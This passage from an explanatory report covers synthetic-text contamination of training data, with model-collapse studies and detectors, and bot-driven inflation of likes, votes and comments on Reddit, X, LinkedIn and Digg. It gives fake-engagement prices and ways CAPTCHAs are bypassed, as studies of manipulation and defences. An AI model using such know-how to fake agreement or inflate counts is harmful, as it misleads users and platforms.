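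R₀ / (1 − (1 − α)² × (n − 1)/n)

where R₀ is the error of a first model trained on n human samples. When n is large and half the text is fresh, the final error is 1.33 times R₀. At 10% it is 5.3 times R₀. If a quarter of the text is synthetic, roughly the AI-written share of eligible pages in the August 2026 crawl, the error rises by about 7%.

It can also fall to zero if the datasets keep growing, even when the human share shrinks towards zero, as long as that share shrinks slowly enough. For example, the human share could be 1/t in generation t if the dataset grew in proportion to t². Bakshi and Chakraborty argue that accumulating old data can't have this effect, because another copy of the same archive contains no new information about how people write.

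Their model predicts one next word at a time in a fixed context, and all its synthetic text comes from the most recent model. Real crawls also contain output from many older models.

### Can 1% stop progress?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. In the simplest version of their regression model,

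error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the total number of data points, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the relationship in the synthetic data differs from the real one. More data shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged, so the error can't fall below p²c².

How much this matters depends on the size of p²c². At 1% synthetic data, p²c² is one ten-thousandth of c². If σ² and c² are both 1, p²c² equals the ordinary error once there are 10,000 data points per input variable. At 25%, the two are equal at only 16 data points per variable. A 1% share therefore imposes a limit, but most models would be far from reaching it.

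The result seems to contradict Bakshi and Chakraborty's, but the two papers make different assumptions about the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the mismatch c² fixed while the dataset grows. Bakshi and Chakraborty assume that synthetic text comes from the previous model, so it gets closer to human text whenever that model improves. The papers differ mainly on whether the errors in machine-written text shrink as models get better. Ordinary mistakes may well shrink, but an advertisement that a bot posts as a personal recommendation will be misleading however good the model is.

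Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and a model's imitations of them. Moderate amounts of synthetic text made the models improve more slowly as training data was added. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but did not observe this with the mixtures.

### One name for eight problems

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require the error to grow without limit, some count any increase, and others refer to disappearing variety, lost rare cases, invented content or smaller gains from more data.

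Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. It showed the error of an image generator trained on synthetic data doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who define collapse as error that keeps growing, took it as evidence that collapse had not occurred.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about the original OPT-125m experiment, where the error levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They also object to how readers interpret the bell-curve theorem. Its total error grows without limit because the average drifts away from its starting point, not because rare cases are lost. With n = 100, the expected squared drift equals the original variance after 100 generations.

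The position paper concludes that the most catastrophic predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their human data. Schaeffer and his co-author Sanmi Koyejo had also worked on the accumulation study, so the paper partly defends their own result. Still, the objection is a good one for the public crawl, where human pages remain available. The paper accepts that rare cases are at real risk, and a modest average error can hide their loss. If a model gets worse at a dialect that makes up 0.1% of its test text, the overall score will barely change.

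### What happened in larger training runs

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of text. They mixed unfiltered Common Crawl pages with text from a 7-billion-parameter model, which rewrote web pages in clear prose, turned them into questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters from an outline.

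Machine-rewritten pages did no visible harm. At the larger data sizes, a model trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than a model trained only on ordinary pages. Training only on rewritten pages gave no such speedup. The best share of rewritten pages was usually about 30%.

Training on textbook chapters alone gave clearly worse results, as did training on a mixture that was two-thirds textbook chapters. But a mixture that was one-third textbook chapters overtook ordinary pages after about 20 billion tokens, so the amount of textbook material mattered as well as the type.

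These results suggest that synthetic text doesn't always hold a model back. Part of the benefit may come from tidying up messy pages, since the comparison used an unfiltered crawl. Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of training and no synthetic dialogue, and they mainly measured how well models predicted text, not whether their answers were true. Little can therefore be inferred from their results about the effects of decades of feedback or of training on bots' conversations.

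### What is different about text from closed loops

In the study by Kang and colleagues, the developers chose the source pages, wrote the instructions, filtered the output and measured its effect. Nobody makes such choices for a chain of bots replying to each other, which a crawler collects because it is on a public page. A rewritten page also keeps much of what a person originally wrote, while a bot thread may have no human source.

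Bots also repeat themselves far more than people do. About a third of the messages in Moltbook's first days were exact duplicates. Training weights text by how often it appears, so a template that fills 340 of 1,000 comments has as much influence as 340 different remarks. Spammers repeat what they want to promote, so the most common statements on a site are a poor guide to what its users think.

Replies can make this worse because they look like agreement. If one operator's 50 accounts recommend a cryptocurrency and thank each other for the advice, the page looks like 50 people agreeing, and the text alone doesn't show who owns the accounts. Promotion pushes in one direction, much like the fixed mismatch in Dohmatob and colleagues' equation, whereas random errors from many sources partly cancel out.

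The overall share of such text can also be misleading. Suppose bots write 1% of a training set but 80% of its text about one obscure cryptocurrency. If the equation applied to that topic separately, p² would be 0.64 instead of 0.0001. A few coordinated accounts could distort what a model learns about the cryptocurrency without visibly affecting the model's general performance.

Real contamination also involves many models at once. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) criticizes formal analyses for following a single chain, in which one model trains the next, when thousands of models draw on and add to the same body of text. It compares this to an epidemic that spreads back and forth between models and datasets. Mixing output from different models could help if their errors differ, but it would do little to reduce tendencies they share.

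At least one study, *The Moltbook Files* (2026), has trained a model on posts from real AI agents. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts at three intensities of training. It then evaluated the resulting models with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and had another model rate how well their behaviour matched human values.

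| Training on Moltbook posts | Correct answers on TruthfulQA (single-choice version) | Alignment rating |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 23.1% | 90.6 |
| Medium | 21.2% | 80.0 |
| Heavy | 18.7% | 92.5 |

The truthfulness score fell as training became more intense, but the alignment rating showed no steady trend. Heavy fine-tuning on human posts might also lower truthfulness, so the decline alone doesn't show that the agents' writing caused it. The study included a Reddit sample of the same size to separate the effect of the agents' writing from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

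The researchers trained on the titles and text of posts, not the comments beneath them, and people may have dictated some of those posts. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on real bot-to-bot replies, lets it join the conversation, and trains another model on the result. Researchers could start with the exchanges from Reddit's old GPT-2 communities.

### Old archives, provenance and duplicates

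The simplest way to avoid AI-written text is to use pages from before 2022. Shumailov and colleagues warn of a "first mover advantage" for companies that collected their data early. This advantage is limited for public pages because Common Crawl's old snapshots are free. Old archives do contain spam and text from simple bots. They can keep rare words and older knowledge in a training set, but they don't cover later events, and only new human writing can show how people's language and opinions have changed.

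Records of where each text came from would let developers choose that new writing. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI companies share such information, but they say it is unclear how anyone could track generated text across the whole web. Platforms could help, but only with declared bots. For example, a developer with licensed Reddit data could leave out accounts labeled "App" if the data included that label.

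Deduplication removes repeated text, so it works best on the crudest bot activity. If 1,000 accounts posted the same template word for word, it would keep only one copy. But a language model can word each message differently, so that deduplication misses them and the false appearance of agreement remains. Deduplication also removes text that people repeat for good reasons, such as proverbs and legal clauses.

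Quality filters such as DCLM-Baseline's have a different weakness, because they may favour pages that sound like a chatbot. Shumailov and colleagues note that Google responded to earlier mass-produced writing by ranking content farms lower and giving more weight to trustworthy sites. Judging the site as well as the prose could help here, though a reliable forum can still have bots in its threads.

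### Filtering with a detector

Developers can also discard text that a detector flags. Bakshi and Chakraborty calculated the effect on the training mix. If α is the human share before filtering, then in terms of the detector's error rates

human share after filtering = α × Sp / (α × Sp + (1 − α) × (1 − Se))

Suppose 25% of English pages are AI-written, and a detector catches 66% of the AI-written pages, Open Pangram's lowest result for English, while wrongly flagging 4.5% of the human ones. Removing every flagged page would cut the AI-written share to 10.6%. In Dohmatob and colleagues' equation, this would lower the limit on improvement by more than four-fifths, if the remaining AI-written text were no worse than the text removed. If the detector caught only 36% of AI-written pages, Open Pangram's rate for other languages, the share would fall only to about 18%.

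In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) tried to detect contamination in whole batches of text instead of single pages. Their tool measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of rare phrases falls off, and how much three small language models differ in their predictability scores for the text. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of known human text, allowing for correlations between them. A batch beyond a chosen distance counts as contaminated.

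The combined score ranked 36 small test collections by their share of synthetic text with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means a perfect ranking. Vocabulary alone did slightly better, at 0.97. The task was easy because the synthetic text consisted of repetitive templates that the researchers had written by hand. That text also resembled ordinary bot spam, so a simple vocabulary check may be enough for that kind of contamination.

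Text from four small language models was harder to detect. The AUC for single documents was between 0.81 and 0.97, but each test had only 12 human and 12 generated documents, and results varied considerably between runs. The paper does not compare the tool with Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars, or test it on text from a frontier model or on several generations of recursive output.

A simple method of setting the tool's threshold led it to wrongly flag 21% of human samples in the legal, clinical and encyclopedic categories, when the target was 5%. Setting the threshold on a separate pool of human text lowered the rate to between 4.4% and 6.7% in every category. Most of these samples came from templates made to resemble each kind of document, so real contracts or medical notes could give different results.

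Computing time is another obstacle. On a single processor core, without the usual speedups, the three language models took 3,674 to 7,047 hours per billion tokens. Running them only on borderline batches saved about 62%. Graphics processors would be much faster, but Myakala and colleagues had none to test.

They also tested whether removing suspicious batches improved a model. They hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70% synthetic, fine-tuned a small model on it and asked for the facts. Without filtering, the model recalled all eight when the synthetic text came from templates and seven when it came from a language model. Recall did not change until the researchers removed 75% of the batches, including some that contained the facts. It then fell to six and five, respectively. The synthetic text had barely harmed recall, so filtering could do little to improve it, and the strictest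 setting removed human text that the model needed.

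## What automation does to likes, votes and comment counts

Bots can change what people see without writing anything. Most large platforms rank posts partly by engagement signals, such as likes, votes, replies and shares, and some also pay authors for the attention they attract. A few automated reactions can set off a loop:

1. Bots like a new post or reply to it.
2. The ranking system treats these reactions as a sign of interest and moves the post up.
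3. More people see the post, and so do more bots, since some of them search for popular posts or particular words.
4. Some of these people and bots react too, the count rises, and the post moves up again.

If bots also produce most of the later reactions, the result is a closed loop of bots responding to bots. Even if most of the later reactions come from people, the early ones from bots can determine which of two posts becomes popular.

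Suppose a site puts the post with the most votes at the top, where 1,000 people an hour read it, while 200 an hour read the post below. Post A is slightly better, so 6% of its readers vote for it, compared with 5% of post B's. In the first hour, 100 people read each post. The table shows what happens next, with and without three automated votes for B.

| | A, no bots | B, no bots | A, bots vote for B | B, bots vote for B |
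|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes after one hour | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 (3 automated) |
| Readers in the second hour | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| New votes | 60 | 10 | 12 | 50 |
| Total | 66 | 15 | 18 | 58 |

Because of the three automated votes, B gets 40 more votes from people and A gets 48 fewer. Someone who counted the fake votes later would find that they make up only 5% of B's final total, and deleting them then would still leave B ahead by 55 to 18.

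### How X turns reactions into a ranking

X's system is less direct. In the code that X (2026) published for its For You feed, a model predicts how likely each viewer is to like a post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The basic score is

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of the code, gives weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. The reply weight was 13.5 until August 2026, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). If a viewer has a predicted 4% chance of liking a post and 0.2% chance of replying, the two actions contribute 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. Raising the predicted chance of a reply to 0.6% increases the total to 0.05.

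The weights multiply predictions for one viewer, not the number of likes a post already has, so 1,000 automated likes don't add 500 points. They raise the post's score only if they change those predictions. They could, since the model relies on users' past engagement, but the published weights don't show how large the effect would be.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the code that X released in 2025 and found 13 places where it depended on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X has since published more, including the new weights, but outsiders still can't calculate how much a given number of bots would change a post's ranking.

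### One automated vote on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested whether automated votes change a post's later score on Reddit. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked the newest post every two minutes and, at random, upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Each vote came after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, they recorded the scores of all 93,019 posts and subtracted their own votes.

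One automated upvote raised a post's average final score by 11.02% and its chance of reaching 2,000 points by 24.6%. A downvote lowered the average score by 5.15%. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* gives the average for upvoted posts as a little over 32 points, so the control group averaged about 29. Each automated upvote therefore brought roughly three more points, far fewer than the 13 in the example above.

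Comments responded differently. An upvote had no clear effect on their average score, but a downvote reduced it by 37.4%.

A few posts with enormous scores strongly affect these averages, though upvoted posts still scored significantly higher even without the top 1%. The delay before the vote generally made no significant difference, so the experiment shows that a vote in the first hour matters, but not that voting earlier in that hour matters more.

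This effect could arise because people copy votes they can see, or because they see higher-ranked posts more often. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) presents a statistical method to separate the two, which matters because hiding vote counts would prevent only the copying.

Fake votes have more influence where there are fewer real ones. Vice reported on researchers who easily sent posts to the front page of r/netsec, a computer security community, using fake accounts. They had less success in the busier r/worldnews, although they could still push a post down from 70 points to 30.

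### Three distortions, unevenly measured

An inflated count can mean different things depending on who reacts and who wrote the post:

- Fake reactions to human posts make a person's writing look more popular than it is. Researchers have measured their effect on Reddit, and their price and survival on several platforms.
- Human reactions to AI-written posts are genuine, but they reward authors for using a chatbot. Researchers have measured reactions to such posts, usually without checking that people were behind them. Flagged comments on Reddit mostly scored about the same as others, while Grok's replies on X got fewer likes than people's.
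- Machine reactions to machine posts may involve no reader at all. They are common on Moltbook, but there appears to be no estimate of their share on any mainstream platform.

### What fake reactions cost, and how long they last

NATO StratCom COE bought fake reactions between September and November 2025. Its researchers created 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts from them, and paid commercial sellers to promote the posts. The researchers received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and identified 30,011 fake accounts behind this activity.

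The study puts the cost at €252, or about a quarter of a cent per reaction or view. That total may be a mistake, because the study gives the same one for a separate test with adverts, whose listed costs add up to €251.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks | Price of a fake account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 6.7 |
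| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | 7.2 |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 71.5 |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 8.6 |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 0.8 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | 11.6 |

The study found that VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of their engagement. Counts of banned accounts, which platforms often publish, are therefore a poor guide to whether fake votes remain in the totals.

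Removal can also come too late. Within 72 hours, sellers delivered about 76.5% of what the researchers had ordered, down from about 96% in 2024. If a platform deletes fake likes weeks later, any real reactions they attracted are already in the count. The study didn't measure how many people saw the posts because of the fake engagement. The Reddit experiment measured the effect on later votes, but it is more than ten years old.

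NATO StratCom COE also compared AI-generated posts with manually created ones. Fake engagement arrived faster on the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, but faster on the manual posts on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The fake reactions to AI-generated posts were machines responding to machine-made content, but the researchers had ordered them, so they don't show how often this happens outside the study.

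### AI-written posts on LinkedIn

*AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of reactions to AI-written posts. It used 995,629 public LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, published between June 2025 and February 2026. The researchers used the detector EditLens to score each post from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated). Popular authors may use chatbots more or less than others, so the main analysis compared posts by the same author, which left 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors.

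A post that scored 0.1 higher than its author's other posts received 1.5% more reactions and comments combined. The median post had 76, so the difference is about one extra.

Ten features of the posts accounted for 92.4% of the association between AI scores and engagement. Length accounted for 59.9%, links for 34.0%, and requests for engagement, such as asking readers to comment or follow, for 4.8%. Formatting and emotional tone offset a small part of it. Posts with higher AI scores were longer and had fewer links, and both traits were associated with more engagement. A post twice as long as the author's others received 24% more engagement, and a post with a link received 17% less. An author who wrote longer posts and left out links might therefore gain nearly as much engagement without using a chatbot.

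Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 received 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of the period, while those whose score fell by at least that much received 6.4% less. The first group also posted 10.7% more often, but the second group posted 4.5% more often too, so using AI more can't be the only reason people posted more.

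The study doesn't show that AI writing caused the extra engagement, because people may use a chatbot mainly for the posts they most want to succeed. The score also partly reflects style. Posts from before ChatGPT averaged 0.390, compared with 0.504 for recent ones, and EditLens placed 6.56% of the older posts in its most heavily AI-generated class. Testing for the same association in the older posts would help separate the effect of a polished style from the effect of using a chatbot.

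The study also can't show whether the reactions came from people, because Wu and colleagues analysed only how many each post received. One automated reaction on a typical post would be enough to produce the 1.5% difference if bots favoured posts with higher scores. They might, because those posts more often asked readers to comment, sometimes with a specific word in exchange for a file or advice, and a program can do that as easily as a person. Comparing posts by the same author doesn't solve the problem, since an author can buy reactions for only some posts.

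To find out what share of reactions come from automated accounts, researchers would need to label the accounts behind a random sample of reactions. They could start with the data supplier's records of which posts individual authors had commented on or reacted to.

### Digg's two-month return

Digg, a site where users vote on links, was popular in the 2000s. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back with the Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian, and it reopened to the public in January 2026. It closed again two months later.

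In Digg's statement *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell blamed "an unprecedented bot problem". Marketers who try to raise websites in search results had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, and spam arrived within hours of the launch. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside services, but automated accounts kept coming. Mezzell wrote that without trustworthy votes, comments and engagement, "you've lost the foundation a community platform is built on".

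Votes are especially important on a site like Digg because they decide what everyone sees. Like r/netsec, a new site also has few real votes to outweigh the fake ones. The spammers' interest in Google suggests that some of them cared more about its search rankings than about Digg's readers.

The statement is a company's explanation of its own business failure, and it contains no figures for the share of accounts, votes or comments that were automated. Mezzell also blamed the difficulty of drawing people away from established sites. Daily Dot quoted a post from Digg's X account that gave a different reason for the layoffs, saying the company hadn't "found the right product-market fit yet". Bots may have made it harder to attract users, but Digg might have failed even without them.

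Digg had prepared for bots. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* describes the company's plan to combine several signs that a user was genuine, possibly including proof that they owned a product before they could join a community devoted to it. Digg has not published enough to show which of these checks it used or how bots got past them.

### Paying for attention

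X has given people a direct financial reason to inflate counts. In 2023, it began sharing revenue from adverts in reply threads with paying subscribers, TechSpot reported. Under the later terms, a subscriber needed 5 million impressions (views) in three months and 500 verified followers to qualify (Mercante, 2026, *X creates a new revenue model for creators*). People could earn money by copying others' posts or provoking anger. *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles a man who had made $80,000, typically $3,000 to $10,000 a month.

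X tightened the rules during 2026. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July X was using Grok to find accounts that begged for engagement and remove them from the scheme. On 8 September X began replacing the scheme with its *Original Content Rewards Program*, which pays only for views by subscribers in the main feed and counts each account once per post. The new program bans automated engagement and doesn't pay for posts created or published by automated means. Authors must verify their identity to be paid, and views of their replies no longer help them qualify.

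These rules limit what a bot farm can earn. A thousand subscribed bots can add at most 1,000 paid views to a post, however often they load it, and each bot needs its own subscription. But X checks the identity of the people it pays, not of everyone who views their posts, so the payment scheme still depends on X detecting fake subscribers.

TikTok and YouTube also pay creators, and much of the money often goes to the most popular ones. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models creators who value both attention and direct payments. Attention can also bring in money from other sources, such as sponsors, so ending the platforms' payments would remove only part of the incentive to fake attention.

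Payments can also increase output more than engagement, as tokens did on Farcaster. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) found that participation and output rose sharply after Weibo, a Chinese social network, began paying users for notes that correct misleading posts. Engagement per note fell from 1.73 to 1.28 on a logarithmic scale. The study estimates a loss of 1.46 relative to its model's prediction that engagement would have risen to 2.73 without the payments. About two-thirds of the estimated loss comes from that predicted rise.

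### Making fake votes more expensive

Platforms can give less weight to votes from new or suspicious accounts. In the earlier example, two automated votes after the first hour are enough to put B ahead of A. If a vote from a new account counts as a tenth of a normal vote, the operator needs 11. With fake X accounts, that raises the cost from about 3 cents to 14 cents, which would hardly deter anyone. Eleven fake VKontakte accounts would cost nearly €8. Weighting works much better when accounts are expensive, but an operator can get around it by buying old accounts with a good record.

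This protection also reduces the weight of honest newcomers' votes. A newly launched site, like Digg, has almost no account history to use. X's 2025 code included a reputation score from 0 to 100, but there appears to be no public measurement of how well it reduces the influence of bots. Steemit weighted votes by wealth instead, and its large stakeholders rented out their voting power to bots.

Proof of personhood, a stricter approach, requires evidence that each account belongs to a different living person, ideally without revealing who that person is. No published experiment seems to show how much it reduces fake votes on a large platform. VKontakte's high account price is only indirect evidence for identity checks, because the price in the table is for ordinary accounts, while the platform's government-run identity verification is required for advertisers. NATO StratCom COE left VKontakte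 out of the advertising test because of that requirement.

Lighter checks cost little to defeat. In the same study, X and Instagram required automated sign-ups to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop programs, but the researchers could pay an outside service to solve it. Bluesky immediately suspended the accounts the researchers created automatically, but removed none of the fake engagement they bought from other accounts.

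Even a perfect proof of personhood would only limit each person to one account. An operator who needed 11 votes would have to recruit 11 people, but people could still let software vote for them or rent their accounts to a seller. Some genuine users would also leave or lose their vote because they lacked the right documents or didn't want to share them.

A platform can also make early votes matter less. If the site in the example ranked posts by votes per reader, B would lead after the first hour with 8%. By the end of the second hour, B would have 58 votes from 1,100 readers, or 5.3%, and A would have 18 from 300, or 6%. A would move back to the top unless the bots kept voting. X also reserves some exposure for posts that have had little attention. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X can lift one post by a small account to around 15th or 16th place in a feed.

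Showing posts in random order would reduce bias in votes the most. Glenski and Weninger cite an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order produced the least biased votes, while ranking by popularity gave inconsistent results because small early differences grew. But readers would have to scroll past many posts that don't interest them.
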